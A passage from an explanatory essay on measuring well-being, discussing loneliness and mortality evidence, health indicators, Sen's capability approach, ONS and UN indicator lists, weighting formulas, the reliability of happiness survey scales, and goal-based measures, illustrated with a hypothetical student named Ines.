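WHO links loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year, and its plain-language summary presents loneliness as the cause. The studies of older adults can't establish this, because illness can both isolate people by keeping them at home and lead to an early death. Poverty or depression could also lead to both.

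Akinyemi, Eze and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out some of these explanations in *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States*. They paired 28,944 patients whose medical records mentioned loneliness or a related problem with patients of similar age, sex, ethnicity and medical history. The first group died at a rate 52% higher over one year and 29% higher over five. After five years, 11.3% of the first group had died, compared with 9.7% of the second. But patients with the same diagnosis, such as heart failure, can differ greatly in how sick they are. The gap was widest in the first year, as it would be if doctors had tended to note such problems in patients who were already declining. The "related problems" also included burn-out and difficulty adjusting to a new stage of life, so it isn't clear how many of these patients were lonely.

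*Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health* uses stronger methods, on data from up to 414,432 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. One method compares siblings. Because they share much of their family background, a poor childhood home is less likely to explain a difference between them. Another uses genetic variants that are more common in lonely people. People have these variants from conception, so later illness cannot have caused them, but the variants might affect health in ways unrelated to loneliness. The researchers found evidence that both loneliness and isolation worsen mental health, and that loneliness worsens general health. They found no evidence of an effect on specific physical illnesses, but could not rule one out.

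The effect of loneliness on mental health is therefore better established than its effect on the body. Loneliness would be reasonable to measure even if it had no effect on the body, because hedonists can say the pain makes a life worse, and desire theorists can say the same of the unmet desire.

### Three ways to measure health

Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years that newborns would live if death rates at each age stayed as they are today. Deaths are easy to verify, and many countries have long records of them. But life expectancy describes a population, so a doctor could not use it to judge how Ines is doing. It also counts a year in constant pain the same as a year in good health.

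Healthy life expectancy counts only the years that people spend in good health. ONS puts it at 60.7 years for boys and 60.9 for girls in the UK in 2022 to 2024, down from 62.7 and 63.7 in 2011 to 2013. These figures are partly subjective, because ONS decides which years are healthy from people's own answers about their general health. If people became more willing to call their health poor, the figures would fall even if nobody died sooner or became more ill.

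Diagnosed illness depends less on what patients think of their health, but it does depend on whether they see a doctor. When a poor district gets its first clinic, recorded diabetes will probably rise even if nobody is sicker.

People's ratings of their own health help predict their risk of death. *Mortality prediction with a single general self-rated health question* (DeSalvo et al., 2006) combined data from 22 groups of people whom researchers had followed over time. Those who called their health "poor" were 1.92 times as likely to die during the study as those who called it "excellent". The connection held in studies that took account of existing illnesses and depression, so people seem to notice things about their health that aren't in their medical records.

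Self-ratings of health are much worse for comparing populations. In *Health: perception versus observation* (2002), Sen pointed out that people in Kerala lived longer than people in any other Indian state but reported the most illness, while people in Bihar, who had shorter lives and poor medical care, reported the least. Sen attributed this to Keralans having more schooling and better access to doctors, which helped them recognise illnesses that people in Bihar took for granted. A government that used self-reports to decide where to send doctors would have favoured Kerala, even though Bihar needed them more. Self-ratings are less of a problem within one population, where people have similar ideas of good health.

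### Do good conditions and good ratings go together?

The most-cited comparison is Oswald and Wu's *Objective Confirmation of Subjective Measures of Human Well-Being* (2010), which tested whether Americans are more satisfied with their lives in states where conditions are better. Oswald and Wu used life-satisfaction answers from 1.3 million people in a US health survey between 2005 and 2008. They adjusted each state's average for differences in income, age and other characteristics, so that they were comparing similar people in different states.

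They measured conditions with an existing ranking of the states by such things as sunshine, commuting time, violent crime, air quality and local taxes. The economists who made the ranking inferred the importance of each condition from wages and housing costs, without asking anyone how they felt. They reasoned that people accept lower pay or higher rents to live somewhere pleasant.

The correlation between conditions and satisfaction was 0.6, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Squaring it gives 0.36, so differences in conditions account for a little over a third of the variation in satisfaction between states. That is a strong result for two sets of data from separate sources, and good evidence that people's answers reflect more than their passing moods.

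Conditions may not predict an individual's satisfaction as well as they predict a state's average, because averaging over thousands of people smooths out differences in temperament and luck that are large between individuals. The ranking also depends more on people's attitudes than the word "objective" suggests. Sunshine is a fact about a state, but it counted in the state's favour only to the extent that people would give up money for it. Oswald and Wu's result is therefore at least as much evidence that satisfaction agrees with people's choices as that it agrees with facts.

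People's attitudes can also worsen while conditions improve. The ONS reports that British output per head was 0.9% higher in early 2026 than a year before, while consumer confidence in April was at its lowest since October 2023. Both figures could be right, since people may have been worried about the future.

### What people could do if they chose

Suppose another student at Ines's university has as few contacts as she does, but is desperate for friends and doesn't know how to make any. A count of contacts gives both the same score. Sen's capability approach can distinguish them without relying on how satisfied they are.

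Sen used the word "functionings" for the things a person does or is, such as eating well or taking part in village life. A person's "capability" is the range of functionings she could achieve if she chose. In his standard example, someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the one who is fasting could eat. Sen also argued that possessions are a poor guide to capability, because people differ in what they can do with them. For example, a bicycle gives little mobility to someone whose legs are paralysed.

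Under this approach, Ines is better off than the other student because she could have company if she wanted it. The women in Andhra Pradesh also count as deprived even before they began to demand clean water.

The capability approach is difficult to put into practice, because surveys and records mostly show what people do, not what else they could have done. Some survey questions come close to measuring this. Gallup asks people whether they have relatives or friends they can count on in trouble, and 80% of Leblang and Wesselbaum's sample said yes. But a person may not find out whether she can count on them until she is in trouble. Sen also declined to set a fixed list of capabilities, preferring to leave the choice to public discussion in each society. Nussbaum drew up a list of ten because she thought a definite list was needed to hold a government to account.

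The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations (UN) has published since 1990, is the best-known measure to come out of this way of thinking. It gives each country a score from 0 to 1 for life expectancy, schooling and income per head, and combines the three scores with equal weights. It is much cruder than Sen's theory, because it covers what people have achieved and not what they could achieve, and it leaves out friendship and safety. But it gives governments a number to consider alongside GDP, and it doesn't rely on asking people how they feel.

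### The UK and UN lists

Other official systems publish many indicators side by side, in what statisticians call a dashboard. ONS publishes 59 measures of national well-being each year, on ten topics from relationships to the environment. It also updates a set of seven every quarter. The table shows these seven from ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026), published in September.

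| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure or change | Self-report of a feeling or opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with low life satisfaction | 5.0% | 6.4% in 2021 | Yes |
| Adults in good or very good health | 70.5% | 74.5% five years earlier | Yes |
| People aged 16–24 not in education, work or training | 13.0% | 9.7% five years earlier | No |
| Adults who trust most people | 65.3% | No significant change in a year | Yes |
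| Adults who trust the UK government | 25.1% | No change in a year | Yes |
| GDP per head | – | Up 1.0% in a year | No |
| Share of energy from low-carbon sources | 21.2% | 18.9% five years earlier | No |

Most of the seven quarterly measures are proxies. For example, ONS uses trust in others to represent social capital. The choice also depends on the available data. ONS had to pause its quarterly estimates of greenhouse gas emissions, so it uses the low-carbon share of energy instead. Loneliness is among the 59 measures but not the seven, so someone who reads only the quarterly figures could miss a rise in loneliness for months.

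In May 2026, a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General proposed a list of 31 indicators for every country (*Counting What Counts*, 2026). Five concern peace, human rights and the planet, 14 people's well-being now, six inequality and poverty, and six what the present generation will leave to later ones.

Seven of the 31 depend on people reporting feelings or opinions. They are the shares of people who:

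- have felt discriminated against or harassed in the past year
- feel safe walking alone near home after dark
- felt lonely for a lot of the previous day
- were satisfied with their last experience of public services
- think most people can be trusted
- have confidence in the civil service

The seventh is life satisfaction. Several other indicators also rely on surveys, but measure events or activities, such as violence by a partner or hours of unpaid housework. The experts wanted both kinds of evidence because people's perceptions often differ from objective indicators, and they thought the difference could reveal what the objective data miss.

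The group considered more than what makes a life go well when it chose its indicators. It favoured data that many countries already produce, and took close to half the indicators from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Many of the people it consulted warned against politically sensitive measures. These precautions are sensible if governments are to adopt the list, but they could leave out an important part of life because it is awkward to discuss or expensive to measure. The group says that the list doesn't fully capture mental health, and that there is more to social cohesion than loneliness.

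The data are patchy even for the indicators the group chose. Only 18% of countries have figures on satisfaction with public services, and only 26% on feeling safe after dark. In early 2026, the latest figures for healthy life expectancy were from 2021. Data on loneliness and life satisfaction cover more than 140 countries, but they come from Gallup, a private company, and the group wants governments to run their own surveys.

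Separate indicators also don't show whether the same people have several problems. If 20% of a country's people are lonely and 20% are ill, these may be the same people or entirely different people. The group therefore included an index of overlapping deprivations, though the index mainly concerns poverty and would not identify people who are both lonely and ill.

A list of 31 numbers does not show whether a country is doing better overall when some go up and others go down. The group recommended developing a few headline figures to publish beside GDP, but its members could not agree on any. They described one possible figure that would adjust average household income for inequality, and another that would also reduce it where health, the environment or other conditions fell below a benchmark, with weights based on people's preferences.

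### Why the facts do not settle the weights

The disagreement is easier to understand with only two indicators. Suppose place A scores 0.90 out of 1 on health and 0.35 on companionship, while place B scores 0.60 on both. The ordinary average adds the scores and divides by two:

- A: (0.90 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.625
- B: (0.60 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.600

So A is ahead. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the square root:

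- A: √(0.90 × 0.35) ≈ 0.561
- B: √(0.60 × 0.60) = 0.600

Now B is ahead. Nothing about either place has changed, and both formulas give health and companionship equal weight.

The ordinary average and the geometric mean differ in how far plenty of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. With the ordinary average, a gain of 0.01 in health always makes up for a loss of 0.01 in companionship. With the geometric mean, a small gain counts for more when it is in the lower score. In A, where health is 0.90 and companionship is 0.35, an extra 0.01 of companionship is worth about 2.6 times as much as an extra 0.01 of health (0.90 divided by 0.35). Someone who thinks that good health is little comfort to people with no one to talk to will prefer the geometric mean, but she cannot show that it is correct by collecting better data on health or companionship.

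The UN made this choice for the HDI in 2010, when it replaced the ordinary average with the geometric mean so that a high score in one area would no longer fully offset a low one in another. In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) showed that the new formula gave much less weight to extra years of life in poor countries than in rich ones. A poor country where life expectancy was falling could still raise its score with a little economic growth.

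The ranking also depends on how much weight health gets. A comes out ahead if that weight is more than about 45% with the ordinary average, or more than about 57% with the geometric mean. If the weight is between those figures, the two formulas rank the places differently.

Even the choice of zero point on a scale can decide which place ranks higher. Suppose a statistician notices that no place has ever scored below 0.20 on companionship, and rescales the scores so that 0.20 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. A's companionship score falls to about 0.19 and B's to 0.50. A's ordinary average is now about 0.544 and B's is 0.550, so B is ahead even on the formula that used to favour A.

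A theory of well-being would narrow the options. A hedonist could ignore both formulas and find out how people in A and B feel, and a desire theorist could ask which mixture of health and company they want. Either would first have to persuade everyone else that the facts they use, about feelings or wants, are the ones that matter. A government can avoid choosing a formula by publishing the two scores separately, but it will still have to weigh health against companionship when it decides whether to fund a clinic or a community centre.

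## What do reports of happiness and life satisfaction measure?

A government that does not want to choose weights for health and companionship can ask people how their lives are going and let them weigh these things themselves. Surveys have included such questions for decades, but nobody wrote them for this purpose. Marriage researchers, psychologists, gerontologists and others wrote them between the 1920s and the 1970s for their own research, according to *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023).

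### The questions

Four common questions each take an answer from 0 to 10.

| Question | Wording | A survey that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" | ONS |
| General happiness | "Taking all things together, how happy would you say you are?" | European Social Survey |
| Happiness yesterday | "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" | ONS |
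| Ladder | Respondents picture a ladder running from the worst possible life for them to the best, and say which step they are on | Gallup World Poll |

Some surveys offer fewer answers. The US General Social Survey lets people choose only between "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy".

Psychologists can also prompt people during the day to say how they feel at that moment. The day reconstruction method, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues proposed in 2004, is a cheaper substitute. In the evening, the respondent logs what she did that day, who was with her and how she felt. Both methods are still expensive, so large surveys rarely use them.

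The choice of question matters because the questions don't all measure the same thing, and their answers often disagree. Across individuals, the correlation between life satisfaction and positive feelings is only about 0.40. In one set of surveys, women reported more depression and loneliness than men, but also more happiness and life satisfaction.

### Signs that the answers carry information

If people made up their answers on the spot, the answers would change from one interview to the next. In 2008 the economists Alan Krueger and David Schkade reported on 229 women who answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for feelings recorded by the day reconstruction method. Few lives change much in two weeks, so a good part of the difference between people's answers must be noise. The questions are therefore much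 better suited to comparing large groups than to judging how one person is doing.

The answers also predict what people do, and they are linked to later health. *Why single-item measures of wellbeing are best* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which life satisfaction predicted election results better than economic measures did, and other research in which it predicted migration between countries. In 2008, Yoichi Chida and Andrew Steptoe pooled studies of initially healthy people and found that those with more positive well-being died at a rate 18% lower than the rest. Some of them probably felt well because they were in better health to begin with, but in that case their answers still reflected a real difference in health.

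People who know a respondent tend to agree with her answers about her happiness and life satisfaction, and Oswald and Wu found that average life satisfaction in US states correlates with living conditions there. The answers clearly contain information, but this evidence does not show which part of a person's life they describe.

### What people have in mind when they answer

In the first survey for *What Do Happiness Data Mean* (2021, revised 2023), Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues asked each of 3,040 American adults one of eight well-being questions. Respondents then moved sliders to show how much weight they had given to various parts of life, periods of time and groups of people. For most of the questions, including life satisfaction, general happiness and the ladder, respondents gave more weight to "right this moment" than to "entire life so far".

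Sliders are hard to interpret, because someone who is unsure may leave them near the middle. A second survey, of 1,497 people, therefore gave each respondent 100 points to divide between periods. For happiness yesterday, 88 points went to the past week on average. For life satisfaction, general happiness and two newer questions about personal and family well-being, the averages were:

- 47 to 58 points for the past week
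- 15 to 17 for the rest of the past month
- 10 to 14 for the rest of the past year
- 6 to 9 for anything earlier
- 11 to 14 for the whole of the future

Small changes in wording had large effects. Adding "yesterday" to a question about happiness moved most of the weight to the past week. When respondents rated their "overall personal well-being", they gave 84 points to themselves and 10 to their families. When the question was about "you and your family", they gave themselves 40 and their families 54. For life satisfaction, they gave themselves 72, so it isn't a purely personal measure either.

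People may not know how they arrived at an answer, especially when they took a median of 12.6 seconds to give it, and some may have invented a plausible account afterwards. But the weights respondents gave to health, income and other parts of life correlated at 0.77 with the importance people gave to similar things in an earlier study of hypothetical choices. The weights also changed sensibly with the wording, which would be unlikely if the slider responses were meaningless.

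The small weight on the future is a serious problem for someone whose goals are still ahead of them. Suppose Ines is in the final year of her training and works nights at a clinic. She would rate her life so far at 4, but expects the years after she qualifies to be a 9. If she gave the future 13 points out of 100, the weighted average would be (0.87 × 4) + (0.13 × 9) = 4.65. If she gave it as much weight as everything before it, the average would be 6.5. A classmate who gave up the course for an undemanding job might well report a higher number than Ines, even if both of them would rather be in her position.

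The future can still affect Ines's answer by changing how she feels now. The second survey didn't capture this effect, because respondents were instructed to report only which period they thought the question was about and to leave out anything that merely influenced how they felt. Ines's hopes may cheer her up, and her impatience may lower her mood. Either would change her rating, but a researcher couldn't infer from that change how likely she is to open the hospital.

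The period people have in mind also matters when economists put a price on misfortunes. They compare the effects of unemployment and income on satisfaction to work out how much money would make up for losing a job. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues explain that the result is a single payment if people are rating the present, but a payment for every year if they are rating their whole lives, which makes the total many times higher. Economists have made both assumptions, sometimes about the same survey question.

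In the second survey, people aged 18 to 35 gave the past week about ten points more than people over 55 did. Comparing young and old people's answers therefore partly means comparing different periods of time, though this age difference was much weaker when people were asked about their happiness yesterday.

### The effect of earlier questions

In 2008 Gallup asked roughly 1,000 Americans a day to place themselves on the ladder, right after asking them about politics. The average jumped when the political questions changed, so Gallup ran an experiment. From January 2009, a random half of respondents skipped the political questions and began with the ladder.

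Deaton (2012), in *Financial crisis and well-being*, compared the two halves and found that the political questions lowered the average ladder score by about 0.6 of a step. The ladder fell by the same amount during all of 2008, the year the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to produce the same drop, based on the usual effect of unemployment on the ladder. Deaton's explanation was that Americans dislike politicians so much that thinking about them makes their own lives seem worse.

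In April 2009 Gallup added a question between the political questions and the ladder, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal lives. The gap shrank to less than 0.1. But the political questions also affected answers some 16 questions later, making people 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. Reports of smiling, enjoyment and happiness didn't change detectably. This doesn't show that questions about feelings are more robust, because they came even later in the interview and the effect may have worn off by then.

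The error made Americans' well-being appear to have recovered from the crisis by the end of 2010. After Deaton adjusted for the political questions, average well-being was still below its January 2008 level.

A statistics office can largely avoid this problem by asking about well-being first and keeping the questions in the same order. Low response rates are harder to deal with. Only 17% of the people ONS approached in early 2023 took part in its well-being survey, and the other 83% might have answered differently.

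### One person's 7 and another person's

Two people who feel the same may choose different numbers, because one regards 10 as unattainable and the other gives a 10 to any good week. Such habits differ between groups, so they add more than random noise to the results. Average reported well-being tends to differ between countries where schools set a higher pass mark and those where the pass mark is lower, presumably because people learn at school what counts as a good score.

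Researchers usually correct for differences in how people use the scale by asking every respondent to rate the lives of invented people, described in short vignettes. If one respondent rates all these lives higher than another does, researchers can infer that the first uses the scale more generously. Mallory Montgomery applied this correction to the ladder, on which women usually score higher than men. Women also rated the invented people's lives higher, and after the correction their own average was lower than men's.

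That reversal assumes that respondents picture the same life when they read a vignette and that they use the scale the same way for strangers as for themselves. Someone with a bad back may imagine an invented patient's pain more vividly than others do, which would violate the first assumption. Formal tests have mostly rejected these assumptions, so Montgomery's result is better evidence that how people use the scale could matter than that men are happier.

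Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues prefer to include questions that have nothing to do with well-being, such as how dark a circle is. Suppose most people rate a pale circle 20 out of 100 and a dark one 80, but Ines rates them 30 and 70. Her ratings differ by 40 points, while most people's differ by 60. To convert one of her ratings to the scale most people use, a researcher subtracts 30, multiplies by 60/40 and adds 20. Her life satisfaction of 7 out of 10, or 70 out of 100, becomes 80.

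Ratings of circles are correlated with ratings of life, and general rating habits account for roughly two-thirds of the differences in scale use in the group's data. Ratings of circles can't show whether someone is specifically reluctant to admit to being unhappy, so researchers still need vignettes or something like them to detect that.

### Can anyone rank average happiness?

Even if everybody used the scale in the same way, the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" might not be the same size as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". If everyone in town A is pretty happy, while in town B 40% are not too happy and 60% are very happy, then coding the answers 1, 2 and 3 gives A an average of 2.0 and B an average of 2.2. If the lowest answer is coded 0 instead, because being not too happy is worse than the even spacing implied, A still averages 2.0 but B falls to 1.8. Both codings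 keep the answers in the right order, and the survey does not show which is correct.

*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows that comparing the average happiness of groups is harder still, because each answer covers a range of feeling. Suppose 90% of one group and 80% of another say they are "very happy", and everyone else says "pretty happy". The second group could still have the higher average if its very happy members are ecstatic and those in the first group are barely happy enough to choose that answer. Without further assumptions, a researcher can be certain of the ranking only if every answer in one group is higher than every answer in the other, which never happens in practice.

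Economists usually also assume that feelings in each group follow a bell curve. Even then, the ranking of the groups' average happiness stays the same under every rescaling only if both curves have the same spread. If one is wider, stretching the top of the scale raises that group's average relative to the other's, and stretching the bottom lowers it. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research with rescalings they considered plausible. One was the Easterlin paradox, the finding that countries do not become happier on average as they grow richer.

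One way around this problem is to compare medians. The median is the answer of the person in the middle, and no rescaling that keeps the answers in order can change which of two medians is higher. In the example, B's middle person is very happy and A's is pretty happy, however the answers are coded. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out that many published estimates still hold if they are read as estimates of the median instead of the mean. But the median doesn't reflect how badly off the unhappy 40% of B are. And with only three possible answers, two groups will often have the same median answer, so a researcher has to assume a shape for the curve again.

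Other economists have asked how strange a rescaling would need to be to reverse a result. In a Dutch survey, people rated their happiness both from 1 to 10 and from 1 to 100. Those who chose the same number on the short scale gave similar ratings on the long one, whichever group they belonged to. Many of the reversals would require large differences between groups that the short scale hides. This is reassuring about 11-point scales, but much less so about questions that offer only three phrases as answers.

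The most extensive reply is Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026). They ran experiments on how people use response scales and found that the steps between points are only slightly uneven. They then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers, allowing for unevenness of that size. This seldom changed whether a factor raised or lowered people's answers, but it often changed how large the factor's effect was compared with another's.

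Bond and Lang are right that the answers alone cannot establish a ranking, but most rankings seem reliable once there is evidence about how people use the scale. A researcher can be fairly confident that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but much less confident that it is, say, twice as bad as divorce. A government needs the second kind of claim to decide how to divide a budget.

### Getting used to illness

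People who become ill or disabled often report higher well-being than outsiders would expect. Researchers disagree about how far their well-being recovers. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas reported that when people in German and British surveys became disabled, their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to very large drop, and recovered little afterward. A year later Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, also using British data, estimated that people regained about 30% to 50% of what they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was.

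If scores recover, people may feel better, or they may have changed what they count as a 7. A man who has spent months in hospital may give his first week at home an 8, although he would once have called such a week a 5. In an early draft of *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2016) found that at least one of two assumptions is false: that happiness has a bell-shaped distribution among both disabled and non-disabled people, and that the two groups use the scale in the same way. Their test does not show which one.

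Heather Lacey and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations by asking patients with a particular disease, and people without it, to rate the quality of life of someone with that disease and with several others. If patients had simply started using higher numbers, they would have rated every disease higher than people without the disease did. They gave higher ratings only to their own, which suggests that living with it really was better than outsiders imagined. Other researchers have asked people to rate an earlier period of their lives again and compared the new ratings with the original ones. The results are mixed, and most of these studies assume that people remember their past accurately.

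Even a genuine recovery in feeling would not reassure someone worried about adaptive preferences, though it would satisfy a hedonist.

### How psychologists validate a scale

Nobody can hold a questionnaire up against well-being itself to see whether the two match. Psychologists instead use construct validation, which checks whether the scores behave as they should if the questionnaire measures what its designers intended. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, describe the usual procedure:

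1. The researchers define what they want to measure, such as a person's judgement of her own life.
2. They write the questions and decide how to score them.
3. They give the questionnaire to hundreds of people and use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together.
4. They check the scores against other evidence, such as friends' reports, income or scores on similar questionnaires.

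The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". A single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the answers, so the five statements seemed to measure one thing. The researchers also compared the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois with interviewers' ratings of how active and keen to learn they were. The correlation was 0.43, which psychologists consider adequate. It means the ratings account for about 18% of the variation in the scores.

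A good scale should also not correlate with things unrelated to well-being. Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, give eyesight and general intelligence as examples. If people with sharp eyesight got much higher scores, the scale would probably be measuring something other than well-being.

Alexandrova and Haybron think this method is sound but that researchers apply it badly, because they are "theory avoidant". Almost everything people care about is correlated with almost everything else, so very different measures can pass. Ladder-type ratings are more closely related to income, while feelings are more closely related to having friends to count on and being treated with respect. Some researchers concluded that the ratings were better because they respond more to living conditions. More correlations would not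 settle which measure is better, because if hedonism is true, the feelings may be the better measure and well-being may simply not depend very much on income.

Their other example is the PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire. Its designers began with a long list of English words for moods and used factor analysis to drop any that added little statistically. The 20 that remain include "alert" and "attentive" but not joy, sadness or anxiety. A person who was calm and contented all day could get a mediocre score for positive mood. Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to explain why the thing they measure matters for well-being, and to count it against a scale if no theory of well-being gives any importance to what the scale measures.

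In her 2017 book, Alexandrova nevertheless argued that construct validation, done properly, can justify confidence in measures of well-being. Lange and Grünbaum reply that it can't persuade every sceptic. Researchers need a theory of well-being to decide which correlations a scale ought to have, and Alexandrova assumes that they may revise that theory in light of their findings. Many moral philosophers would reject this assumption because they hold that only philosophical reflection can establish what is good for a person, a position Lange and Grünbaum call methodological non-naturalism. A sceptic of this kind can accept that a scale has all the expected correlations and still deny that it measures well-being, because no survey could confirm the theory behind those expectations.

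Their argument seems right, but it doesn't undermine most uses of the scales. Construct validation can still show that a questionnaire measures satisfaction and not, for example, politeness to interviewers. Whether satisfaction is what makes a life go well is a question for theories of well-being, and someone who measures well-being by counting friendships faces the same question about friendship.

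### Is one question enough?

In February 2026 newspapers reported that a single overall question might be the best measure of well-being. Their source was the short paper by Helliwell and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which makes an argument and contains no new experiment. Helliwell and colleagues edit the *World Happiness Report*, which ranks countries by the ladder. They were answering Tyler VanderWeele and Byron Johnson, who favour a Composite Flourishing Index of twelve items on health, relationships, finances, character and so on. The Nordic countries rank highest on the ladder, while Indonesia, Mexico and the Philippines rank highest among the 22 countries in the index.

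Helliwell and colleagues argue that Indonesia ranks far above Sweden on the index because of the weights its designers chose, whereas the ladder reflects how Indonesians and Swedes rate their own lives. They add that a government needs a single outcome to compare policies. They would include health and friendships in the analysis as causes of well-being, not as parts of it.

In *Disagreement about recommendations for measurement of well-being*, Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch reject even the view that one question is better than none. They point out in *Response to Response* that hardly anyone would measure depression or personality with a single item. But a single question about general health predicts death fairly well, which weakens the comparison. A better objection is that the answer depends on which single question people get. When Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues assigned questions at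 random, the median answer was 8 for life satisfaction and 6 for the ladder.

The ladder may not be the best single question for measuring well-being. The Human Flourishing Program's *Is Life Satisfaction a Better Single-Question Measure of Well-Being?* compares it with a question about life satisfaction, using answers from more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. Life satisfaction correlated more strongly than the ladder with health, relationships, meaning and the other parts of flourishing, and slightly more strongly even with financial security. This favours life satisfaction only if a good measure should correlate with these things, which the two camps dispute.

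Helliwell and colleagues are right that a single question spares researchers from choosing weights for health and friendship. But its wording still influences how people weigh different parts of their lives and how much they think about the future. Respondents also seem to give money less weight in their ratings than in their choices, which is one reason Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues recommend asking about several aspects of life. The claim that friendship is merely a cause of well-being is a philosophical position that many objective-list theorists would reject.

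Asking more questions would not necessarily help Ines, though, because she could answer all twelve items of the flourishing index without mentioning the animal hospital.

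## Can people's goals for the future be the measure?

A researcher who wants the animal hospital to count toward Ines's well-being could ask her what she is trying to achieve and check later how far she has got. Psychologists and clinicians have scored goals this way since the 1960s, and the scores directly track progress on plans like hers. Economists have more often asked people to choose between small improvements in their lives, and used the choices to work out how much each part of life matters to them. Researchers can use those results to weight a list of health, income and friendships, which has no weights of its own.

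### Scoring progress on people's own goals

In 1968 Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman proposed goal attainment scaling to judge whether community mental health centres were helping their patients, whose problems were too varied for one questionnaire. The clinician, now usually with the patient, picks a few goals and describes five possible outcomes for each in advance. The outcome they expect scores 0, two better ones score +1 and +2, and two worse ones score −1 and −2.

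Suppose Ines and her tutor set three goals for the year: passing her exams, saving some money and finding a summer job with a vet on the island. She does one step better than expected in her exams and exactly as expected on the other two. Kiresuk and Sherman combined the scores like this:

T = 50 + 10 × Σwx / √((1 − r)Σw² + r(Σw)²)

Here x is the score on a goal, w is the goal's weight, and r is the assumed correlation between scores on different goals, usually 0.3. If each of Ines's goals has a weight of 1, the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is √(2.1 + 2.7), or about 2.19, so her score is about 54.6. Someone who does exactly as expected on every goal gets 50.

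A student who qualified as a vet and one who managed to get out of bed most mornings could both score 50. This may not matter to a clinic, because it wants to know whether each patient got further than seemed likely at the start. But the scores can't show who has the better life, and a person who expects little will find it easy to score well.

People can also disagree about whether someone has reached a goal. In 2006 Kenneth Rockwood and colleagues published a trial in which 130 people with Alzheimer's disease took the drug galantamine or a placebo for four months. When clinicians scored the patients' goals, those on the drug had improved significantly more. When patients and their carers scored them, the placebo group had improved too, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

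The psychologist Brian Little studied goals outside the clinic using personal projects analysis, in which people list what they are currently working on, such as finishing an essay or becoming more outgoing, and rate each project on qualities such as importance, difficulty, enjoyment and progress. In 1983 Little and Ted Palys reported that people who were satisfied with their lives tended to have projects that they enjoyed at the time and found only moderately difficult. Less satisfied people tended to have projects that mattered in the long run but gave them little enjoyment now. Life-satisfaction answers mostly describe the recent past, so Little and Palys may have asked before the long-term projects had had time to benefit people. The finding therefore doesn't show that long-term ambitions are bad for people.

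Some people's goals are not really their own. Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot asked people to rate four reasons for pursuing each of their goals: somebody else wanted them to, they would feel guilty otherwise, they believed in it, and they enjoyed it. Adding the ratings for belief and enjoyment and subtracting those for pressure and guilt gives a score for how well a goal fits the person's own interests and values. If Ines rates pressure 1, guilt 2, belief 9 and enjoyment 8 for the animal hospital, that goal scores 14. In three studies that followed people over time, published together in 1999, people worked harder at goals that fitted them, were more likely to achieve them, and gained more in well-being when they did.

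These studies give a reason to give less weight to a goal that someone adopted out of guilt. But Sheldon and Elliot measured well-being through people's moods and satisfaction, so their results can't show that achieving a goal is good for someone who feels no better afterwards. The goals also weren't assigned at random, so people who choose goals that suit them may differ from others in many ways.

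### From choices to weights

Economists call the value that a person places on one more unit of something, given what she already has, its marginal utility. Suppose Ines rates several aspects of her life from 0 to 100. For small changes, the change in her index of well-being is the sum, over all the aspects, of marginal utility times change in level:

ΔW = M₁Δw₁ + M₂Δw₂ + M₃Δw₃ + …

Each Δw is the change in Ines's rating of one aspect, taken from an ordinary survey. Each M is that aspect's marginal utility, estimated from her choices. If she would choose 3 more points of purpose over 4 more points of health, a point of purpose is worth more than 4/3 of a point of health to her. If she would choose 5 more points of health over 3 more points of purpose, a point of purpose is worth less than 5/3 of a point of health. Further choices might narrow this to about 3/2, the value in the table, which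 covers a year when she worked nights.

| Aspect | Marginal utility | Change in her rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of purpose | 3 | +10 | +30 |
| Physical health | 2 | −6 | −12 |
| Not being lonely | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| **Change in index** | | | **+14** |

By her own weights, Ines had a good year. If all three aspects had a weight of 2, the index would not have moved.

The 14 has no natural unit, because doubling all the weights would double it without changing any of her choices. It indicates that her life improved by her own standards, but not whether it improved more than the life of a classmate whose index rose by 10. The formula is also an approximation that works only for small changes. If her health collapsed, she would probably value each point of it more, so a researcher would have to ask her to choose again.

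### Choosing something other than happiness

If people always chose what they expected to make them happiest, measuring their goals would be a roundabout way of measuring happiness. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people choose this way, using 2,699 Americans: patients in a doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of the public, and students. One scenario compared an $80,000 job that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep with a $140,000 job that had unusual hours and allowed only six. Respondents said which job they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

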